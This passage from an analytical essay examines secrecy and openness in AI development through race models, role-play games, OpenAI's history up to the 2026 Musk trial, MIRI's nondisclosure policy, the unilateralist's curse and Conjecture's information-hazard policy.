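The effect of luck depends on how close the two scores are. When capabilities are public and the race is decisive, the laggard threatens to cut safety until the scores are nearly tied. Adding some luck then changes the leader's chances a lot, and both sides become much more careful because neither would keep benefiting from cutting safety. When capabilities are private, the scores are usually further apart, so a little luck changes the odds less, and a weak state that can't see how far behind it is keeps cutting safety.

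Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information. The two that went badly are the most informative. In one of them, Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. When it learned in 1961 that it had been wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The case is meant to show what a state does when it can't see its rival's capability and believes it is behind. But Khrushchev was lying as well as keeping a secret, and the Americans might have reacted differently to silence.

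Sputnik illustrates a risk of public information, which is that it can speed up a race. President Eisenhower had not given much priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed that the two countries were close. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. The episode is weaker evidence that anyone became less careful.

In the cases that turned out better, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, and most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers don't try to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose all four to illustrate the model, so the cases aren't a test of it.

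The atomic bomb shows how harmful not knowing where a rival stands can be. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail.

It is hard to say whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and less so when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If AI progress comes mostly from spending more on computation, the developer with the most computers can be fairly sure of its lead, and disclosing who is ahead looks riskier. If progress comes mostly from new ideas, luck matters more and disclosure looks safer. Ritchie wanted developers to publish the figures on computation that would help to settle this. While developers keep those figures secret, outsiders can't easily judge whether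 secrecy makes the race safer.

Competitors' beliefs about decisiveness also matter, because they act on them. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid progress could make a race more dangerous, and pointed to experts who thought transformative AI was still decades away. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time remaining have since fallen quickly and that many people now expect AGI within ten years. Emery-Xu and colleagues think private knowledge is safer in the final stages of a race, so the argument for hiding capabilities from rivals has probably become stronger since 2023.

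### Openness also closes the gap

When a developer publishes what its system can do, rivals learn how large the gap between them is. Bostrom had doubts about publishing code or methods because doing so narrows that gap.

The 2013 formula shows how steep this effect could be. With public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, narrowing the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. The risk rises because the leader has less room to be careful, not because anyone has learned anything new about who is ahead.

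Even so, Bostrom expected most of the short-term effects of openness to be good. His view of the longer-term effects depends partly on whose welfare counts. Someone who mainly wants to help people alive today has more reason to want advanced AI soon, and so to accept a tighter race, than someone who gives equal weight to all future generations.

### What happened in role-played races

Role-playing games let competitors lie, steal and attack each other, which these models don't. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024. Participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. They compete to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and they can act openly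 or in secret.

When all research was public, the companies almost always started racing, which supports the developers who fear disclosure. But secrecy didn't work very well either. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events, and players who thought they were safely ahead often found out near the end that a rival had taken their work. Companies also used secrecy against their partners. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI before the safety research is finished, and carries on in private. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually broke those that were made.

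The games also cast doubt on whether a laggard relaxes when it learns that it is far behind. In quite a few of them, the runner-up found out from published research or by spying how close the leader was to finishing, and attacked to stop it. In the models, a laggard can only cut its own safety or accept defeat, so their results don't include this danger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that rivals need to agree well in advance that whoever wins will leave the others their autonomy.

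No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The players running companies had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. This casts some doubt on the fourth premise of the influence-first argument, that those who gain influence will use it well.

This evidence is fairly weak because it consists of three facilitators' impressions. The facilitators also designed the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early, so the governments' ignorance is partly a result of the design. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and they lost nothing real when a disaster happened in the game. The games are more useful for finding moves that the models leave out than for showing how often people would make them.

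### Fixed capabilities, no regulator and no critics

Both models fix each competitor's capability at the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that technology races are too short for states to increase their budgets much. But disclosure can change capabilities, because a rival who learns that something is possible may work out how to do it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the laggard can catch up. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Information that helps it catch up could therefore create a second source of danger.

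The prize for coming first may also be smaller than in the models. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI development may have no finish line. Companies might just keep trying to stay ahead, and a company that comes second can sometimes do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. But a company that comes second can still release something dangerous. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed their model so that the loser's safety mattered as well as the winner's, the danger rose in all three conditions, because each side bore less of the consequences of its own carelessness.

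Neither model includes a regulator, but one is easy to add to the 2013 model. Suppose a law forbids any safety level below 0.5, and both teams know that the gap is 0.2. The laggard can no longer threaten to go below 0.5, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster is then 30%. Without the law, it would be 60% at an enmity of 0.5 and 80% at an enmity of 1. To enforce the law, the regulator has to know what precautions each team takes, but it doesn't have to tell either team how capable the other is.

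Companies usually have some reason to make safe products, even without a special law. Askell and colleagues list customers, liability law and regulation as incentives, but think all three are weaker for AI than in most industries. Customers can reward a safer product only if they can tell it is safer, and few can judge a complex AI system for themselves. A developer that hides bad test results weakens this incentive further, and neither model includes this drawback of secrecy.

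A larger omission is that no team in the models is ever wrong about safety. Each team chooses a level of safety and gets exactly that level. Real developers can be wrong about how safe their systems are, and outsiders can sometimes find the error. The physicists who calculated whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere had no outsiders to check their work. The models include the harm that disclosure does by tightening a race but not the good it does by exposing mistakes, so they are biased towards secrecy.

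The models also represent capability as a number that a team can announce. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two rivals could publish all their results and still disagree about who was ahead. When they publish little, other people guess, and some of them stand to gain from a particular answer. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is really racing the United States to superintelligence. They note that much of the lobbying based on that idea comes from the American technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat.

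The models support one kind of secrecy fairly well: if a race is close and decisive, it may be safer for rivals not to know how close it is. This depends on the rivals still being somewhat cautious when they don't know, and Kokotajlo, for one, thinks they would race at full speed anyway. A developer that relies on the argument also has to believe that the race is close, which it can't know if its rivals are keeping secrets too.

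The argument also applies only to competitors, since a government office or an independent assessor isn't in the race and has no safety work to cut. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that compulsory transparency could play a critical role even if only government officials saw the results. The officials would have to guard those results well, because players in the games often stole each other's secrets.

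## OpenAI: founded to be open, then closed

In models of an AI race, publishing methods is dangerous because it narrows the leader's lead. In 2015, when Google was far ahead in AI and owned DeepMind, OpenAI's founders feared instead that a single company would build AGI and control it. They set up a nonprofit laboratory that would publish its research. By 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its best model and refusing to explain how it had made the model.

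Many of the founders' emails to each other are now public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024. The emails are good evidence of what people thought at the time, but Musk and OpenAI each chose which parts to quote, and both left out awkward ones.

### The plan of 2015

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked Musk whether the incubator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. Altman thought people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. This is the second premise of the influence-first argument, and the atomic physicists had reached much the same conclusion because they feared Germany.

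In June, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The Decoder reports that he also proposed having five people, including himself and Musk, make decisions about the technology for the world's benefit.

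The founders planned from the start to withhold some technology. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a November 2015 email in which Altman promised a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

Three weeks later, OpenAI (2015) said in its founding announcement that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It didn't mention the consent rule, though the original wording hinted at it. In the press release that Conn (2015) copied that day in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible".

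### "Yup"

On 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, emailed Musk about an article on a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden jump from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. Sutskever wrote that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one and OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware could use its work to build the unsafe one. He concluded that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He said it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

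*OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quotes this exchange but ends Sutskever's sentence with an ellipsis. VentureBeat printed the rest, in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". So OpenAI's leaders valued openness partly for recruitment and expected to drop it later, which researchers choosing between OpenAI and Google would probably have wanted to know.

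OpenAI made part of the plan public. On an early "About" page, it wrote that it expected, in the long term, to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. It also promised, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". The page mentions 60 staff, which probably dates it to the second half of 2017. The promise separates a good reason for secrecy from a bad one, and people can compare OpenAI's later conduct with it.

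### The fight over control

By 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever told Musk in July that OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year, go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He presented these as requirements for being in the business of building safe AGI.

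Later that month Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He thought this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to "government project". He put a question mark for the date of the last step.

The founders agreed to create a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote in September that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps sixteen people, which would leave him about a quarter of the influence.

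On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure could still let him become a dictator if he chose to. They wrote that the goal of OpenAI was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", whether by Musk or by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They also had doubts about Altman and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

They also admitted, "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation." They had been afraid of damaging the relationship or losing their partners, and had let the thought of financial returns drive their decisions. To keep the people they thought they needed to build AGI, they had hidden a worry about who would control it. When they spoke up, Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding them until they committed to stay. Their candour lost them their biggest backer, as the third premise of the influence-first argument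 predicts, but OpenAI survived without him.

Brockman worried about candour again in his private journal that November, when Musk wanted a commitment to the nonprofit. He wrote that if they gave one and became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Brockman and Sutskever never made the commitment, because they thought it would be deceptive, and that Musk and his staff knew they preferred a for-profit structure. The fuller entries support OpenAI on the first point, but they also contain the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out", which Brockman doesn't seem to have told Musk.

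A few weeks before Musk left the board in February 2018, Brockman wrote to him that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and "be perceived as a place that provides public good to the research community". In the same email he explained why OpenAI had few papers at a conference, writing, "We don't encourage paper writing". The laboratory did favour large demonstrations, such as a system that played the video game Dota, but its founding announcement two years earlier had promised to encourage paper writing.

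### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI's 2018 Charter turned the private agreement of 2016 into published policy. OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It gave no commercial reasons for secrecy in this passage.

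The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This meant the clause on publishing could be read much more broadly, because if OpenAI can only make AI safe by staying ahead, anything that helps a rival catch up is also bad for safety.

The first big test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, which could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It published a research paper and a smaller version of the model, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable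 numbers in the network) instead of about 1.5 billion.

Researchers argued for months about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defends the decision because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) makes the case for release and points out that OpenAI itself wasn't confident. The company had called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

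OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, to study the effects of each before releasing the next. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It released the full model in November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

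That result doesn't settle who was right. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. The delay could not have lasted long, because OpenAI had published its method. Two recent graduates of Brown University released their own replication in August, before OpenAI released the original.

GPT-2 was a case of low openness and high transparency. OpenAI withheld the weights for nine months, but it publicly disclosed that the model existed, what it could do, what the company feared and what would change its mind.

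### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had a for-profit arm, a famous product in ChatGPT and a major investor in Microsoft, which invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. The GPT-4 Technical Report gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

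The report included the model's results on many tests and a long account of the dangers that testers had found. OpenAI also said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. The details it kept from the public were mainly its methods, which it had published for GPT-2.

Competition was now an official reason for secrecy. Sutskever told The Verge that month that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI's earlier policy of sharing so much had been a mistake.

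OpenAI could argue that its secrecy didn't break its promise not to keep information private "for private benefit", since it needed the lead, and the money that came with it, for its mission. Altman made a similar argument at the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports his testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI. But on that view almost nothing that helps OpenAI counts as a private benefit, so the promise no longer rules out much secrecy.

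### The board fires Altman

The founders had given the board the job of stopping a dangerous release, which a board can do only if the chief executive keeps it informed. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Fortune, 2023). He returned five days later after employees protested, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

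Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors who learn of major products this way are badly placed to catch a dangerous one. ChatGPT itself posed little threat to humanity's safety, so its launch may not have needed the consent that Altman had described in 2015.

OpenAI later hired a law firm to review Altman's firing. According to OpenAI, the firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The judge in Musk's case let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but did not let them tell the jury about an independent investigation.

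### The trial of 2026

In his original complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk called OpenAI "a closed-source de facto subsidiary of the largest technology company in the world", meaning Microsoft. His later federal suit went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. OpenAI denied this and said Musk wanted to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023.

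The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that this was not a trial about the safety of AI, but witnesses still discussed the race to develop AGI. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour, testified that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage. Musk testified that he had wanted a counterweight to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent".

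Each side accused the other of wanting to control AGI. Altman told the jury that the founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person, however well-meaning, should control AGI (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He also recalled his co-founders asking Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Altman said Musk answered that perhaps he should pass it to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

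Musk answered the charge by saying that his majority would have shrunk as new investors came in, much as his stake in Tesla had fallen to around 15%. OpenAI replied that nothing guaranteed he would give up his majority on the board (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*).

Several witnesses testified about Altman's honesty. Former directors said they had removed him over a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said he had undermined her and had not always told the truth. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing. Altman called himself an honest businessperson. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did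 not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

In closing, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI's leaders had grown rich while failing to open-source their technology or put safety first. The defence answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, 2026).

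On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously for OpenAI after less than two hours, concluding that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

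According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors evidently believed that Musk had noticed the conduct he was complaining about more than three years before he sued. He lost because, in their view, OpenAI had not kept it quiet from him. The verdict therefore suggests nearly the reverse of his complaint that the judge had given people a licence to loot charities "if you can keep the looting quiet for a few years".

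### Sincere fear or commercial convenience?

OpenAI's leaders may have sincerely come to think that publishing was dangerous. The early emails support this reading. In private messages written before OpenAI had a product to protect, Altman proposed the consent rule and Sutskever argued for being less open. The company then warned the public in its Charter that it would publish less. It explained its fears about GPT-2, looked for misuse, and released the model when it found little.

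The other reading is that talk of safety gave a business a respectable reason to keep trade secrets. This fits GPT-4 better. OpenAI named competition as a reason for its secrecy, and its chief scientist said competition mattered more than safety in that decision. OpenAI also sold access to the model while hiding how it had made it, which was very good for business. This may still have been consistent with concern for safety, since a company can cut off a customer but can't take back a published method.

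It is hard to tell whether OpenAI became secretive for safety or for profit, because Sutskever's 2016 argument is compatible with both motives. He feared that someone less careful would use OpenAI's work to build an unsafe AI. A company that considers itself the most careful can say this about every competitor, so it can describe any trade secret as a safety measure without lying. The useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the safer choice is not the more profitable one.

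Once anyone can download a model stronger than GPT-4, hiding GPT-4's size and training computation no longer keeps a dangerous capability from anybody. A company that withheld these figures for safety could then publish them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2's weights. But Ritchie found that the leading developers still don't publish their computation figures.

A developer that cares mainly about safety would also publish test results that embarrass it and share its safety techniques with rivals, even when this loses it customers. OpenAI more or less promised in its Charter to share safety research. If it had published more of that research as it published less of its other work, that would be evidence that its safety reasons for secrecy were sincere. Former employees could say what the company chose not to publish, though OpenAI's exit agreements long discouraged them from criticising it.

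It also matters whom the company tells in private. Safety and competition are weak reasons to keep information from an auditor sworn to confidentiality, and no reason to keep it from the company's own board. This is why the directors' 2023 complaint is more damaging than the omissions from the GPT-4 report. If their account is right, Altman was withholding information from the people whose job was to check him.

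The best evidence of why OpenAI withheld details about GPT-4 would be internal records of the decision. The emails that Musk and OpenAI have publicised come mostly from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI had little to sell. Messages from early 2023 could show whether the safety staff or the commercial staff asked for the omissions, and whether anyone proposed publishing the harmless parts.

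## Safety researchers who kept their results private: MIRI from 2018

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its new research private. MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals people intend. It had no products to sell and expected the policy to make it harder to attract donors and recruits, so it is a good case for studying how secrecy affects research when the people keeping the secrets have little money to gain. OpenAI is a less clear case because it did have products, which makes it hard to tell whether it kept secrets for safety or for profit.

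### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI's *2018 Update* describes a policy called "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, the executive director, gave several reasons for the policy.

One reason MIRI kept results private was that research meant to make AI safer might also help people build it faster. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers any faster, and an alignment result like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and an alignment result of that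 sort could lead to more powerful AI years later. Soares thought it was very difficult to know in advance which sort a result would be, and concluded that some might need very long delays before publication.

Another reason was that researchers think more freely when they don't expect to publish. Soares wrote that he and many of them shied away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet worked through. When MIRI held closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private, researchers reported that their brainstorming went further. Under the new policy they could tell colleagues an idea first and worry about its safety later. The only evidence for this effect is the researchers' own impressions, and other features of the retreats may also have helped.

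The remaining reasons had nothing to do with information hazards. Soares thought that MIRI's early ideas were too confused to help anyone else much, and that explaining them took time away from research. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood much about electromagnetism but couldn't express it formally. Most scientists didn't need to read the notebooks and could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce the subject to a few equations.

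MIRI admitted that the policy would have serious drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from outside researchers and have more trouble judging potential recruits, and donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support. It hoped to reduce the recruiting problem but expected to face most of the other drawbacks in full. Even so, it predicted "a significant net speed-up" in its research.

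MIRI said it was leaving persuasion to others and simply trying to solve the problem, so this was not the influence-first argument. It also acknowledged that its case for secrecy would be weaker if deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, was already close to producing AGI, because MIRI's very different line of research would then be unlikely to speed anything up. Soares didn't want to rely on that in 2018, because MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would come. Deep learning has advanced so far since then that the risk of speeding up AGI now looks like a much weaker reason for MIRI's secrecy.

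### How the research turned out

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main secret project had "largely failed". The project had looked for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and control than deep learning. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another senior researcher, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because they were moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether they had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

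It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to this. Outside critics might have found the flaw sooner if the theory was wrong, but publishing would have made less difference if the problem was too hard. People outside MIRI couldn't settle the question without seeing the work, and most of MIRI's other research was also still secret. MIRI warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative of the whole.

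Secrecy seems to have reduced MIRI's donations less than it reduced feedback on its research. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. A few big donors who trust an organisation can fund it for years without seeing many results, which is convenient for its researchers but removes one of the usual checks on whether they are making progress.

In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications were now its top focus. It hoped speaking candidly, which it called "a good default", would bring its views within the range people take seriously. Keeping technical results secret was compatible with telling everyone how dangerous it thought AI was. But MIRI had come to think that persuading the public and governments was more promising than the research it had wanted to protect from distraction.

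### The dispute over private forecasts

By 2019 people were also arguing about secret reasons for expecting AGI soon. A critic on an internet forum where many AI safety researchers write described an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, in case sharing them helped somebody build it sooner. The critic thought that most people who made such claims were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying. Predictions of early AGI attract money, and people can't refute arguments they haven't seen. The critic also reported that a well-regarded person in the field had advised against writing about the technical arguments in public, because readers who thought them through might speed up AI.

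A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended some of this secrecy. If someone expects AGI soon because two existing techniques might work well together, publishing that reason encourages everyone to try combining them. Even a general plan can reveal technical facts. The employee gave the example of the American Space Shuttle, whose official justification made so little sense that the Soviet Union assumed it had a secret use and built a copy. It had no secret use, but if it had, Soviet engineers might have found it by considering what the Americans might know.

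Other people in the dispute thought the secrecy did more harm than good, for four reasons:

- **Unwritten arguments escape scrutiny.** Outsiders can't find the mistakes in them, and safety researchers who rely on a bad forecast may spend years on the wrong problem.
- **Others have to rederive them.** Each newcomer has to reconstruct the argument from hints, or else decide whom to trust.
- **Common knowledge doesn't form.** People have common knowledge of something when they all know it and know that the others know it too. Developers who privately expect AGI soon can't easily agree to slow down if none of them is sure what the rest believe.
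- **Outsiders can't tell a strong private case from a weak one.** Someone with an excellent secret argument and someone with a poor one will both say that they have reasons they can't share, so hearing this gives a listener little reason to believe either of them.

One participant suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their probability of AGI arriving by each date, say roughly how much of it rests on private reasons, and explain the rest. The same participant pointed out that someone who is less sure of an argument has less reason to hide it, since a wrong argument won't help anybody build AGI. The MIRI employee largely agreed. Another suggestion was to show the secret argument to someone both sides trust, who could then say how good it was. That could work between two people, but it is hard to find someone a whole field trusts.

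The critic's account of the incentives was also rather one-sided. Several people replied that most academic researchers at the time thought AGI was far away, and that these researchers also had an incentive to say so, because they feared losing funding and credibility if the excitement collapsed.

AI has since advanced much faster than the sceptics in this dispute expected, and at least one of them later said so. This makes the short forecasts look better, but it doesn't show that the secret arguments for them were good, since a forecast can be right for bad reasons. Outsiders can't check unpublished arguments. If the arguments were good, keeping them secret meant fewer people were persuaded in time to prepare.

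### The unilateralist's curse

People who want to keep a result secret often worry that somebody else will release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this can happen too often even when everybody involved wants what is best for the world. If several people hold a dangerous result and any of them can publish it, whether it gets published depends on the person who most underestimates the danger.

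Suppose that N people hold the result and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five people each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the result gets out about 41% of the time. With ten people, it gets out about 65% of the time.

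Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible example. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Joliot-Curie's decision to publish his group's neutron results in 1939 was similar.

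*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the 41% applies only to people who ignore what their colleagues' silence means. Someone who considers that silence would reason that publishing makes a difference only if nobody else is willing to publish, in which case the others must have seen something wrong with it. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, their silence no longer reveals what they think. If they can't talk to each other, the best they can do is publish a more or less random selection of the results that look safe to them.

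The table applies this model to the same five people. It assumes that half of all results are harmful, that each person judges any result correctly 90% of the time, and that hiding a useful result is as bad as publishing a harmful one.

| How the five decide | Harmful result gets out | Useful result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own judgement | 41% | almost never |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 23% | 5% |
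| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Anyone can veto publication | almost never | 41% |

A majority vote does far better overall than even thoughtful people acting alone. The veto does exactly as badly as the first method, except that it hides useful results instead of releasing harmful ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat these as two forms of the same curse. Their argument supports a shared procedure for deciding what to publish, and it counts equally against letting one nervous person suppress a warning that the others want to give. It has little bearing on a result that only one organisation holds, because nobody else can release it.

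A vote helps only if the voters' mistakes are at least partly independent. Five colleagues who have read the same things and work for the same director may all make the same mistake. People also can't vote on a secret until someone tells them what it is, and telling them may be the disclosure in dispute. Scientists have sometimes decided together anyway. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year.

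It also matters who gets a vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might sometimes include outsiders, such as the people a decision affects. Otherwise, insiders who benefit from a secret could outvote anyone who wanted to expose it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and notes that people tend to bring up the curse to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks may historically have done more good than harm, but they think scientists today are less deferential than they once were and so need more restraint.

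### Conjecture's written policy

*Information Hazard Policy* (2022), from the AI safety startup Conjecture, is an example of a shared procedure. It applied only to information that could speed up AGI, and expressly excluded information that was merely bad for Conjecture's reputation. This limit is useful, although a technique for training AI faster, which the policy would cover, is also a valuable trade secret.

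The policy sorts projects into three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, only certain groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret. A coordinator, normally the chief executive, knows about every secret and private project. Staff who are asked directly should admit that they are keeping some things secret and explain why.

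Conjecture used the same kind of arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse to justify limiting secrets even among its own staff. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 74%.

Conjecture's policy allows a private project to be made public only if every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company agree. MIRI's 2018 announcement set out no comparable outside check. But Conjecture was still asking outsiders to take part when it published the policy. The people it was considering, including Yudkowsky, were also prominent in the same small field, so they might have been prone to similar mistakes.

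Requiring every member to agree gives each of them a veto. If each member has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a harmless result would stay private 41% of the time with five members and 65% with ten. Discussion would probably lower these figures, but a majority vote within the project would lower them much further.

Conjecture also told staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth and keep it out of writing where possible. This makes leaks less likely but makes it harder for colleagues to check each other's reasoning. The German army's need-to-know rule seems to have made Bothe's graphite work harder to check in the same way.

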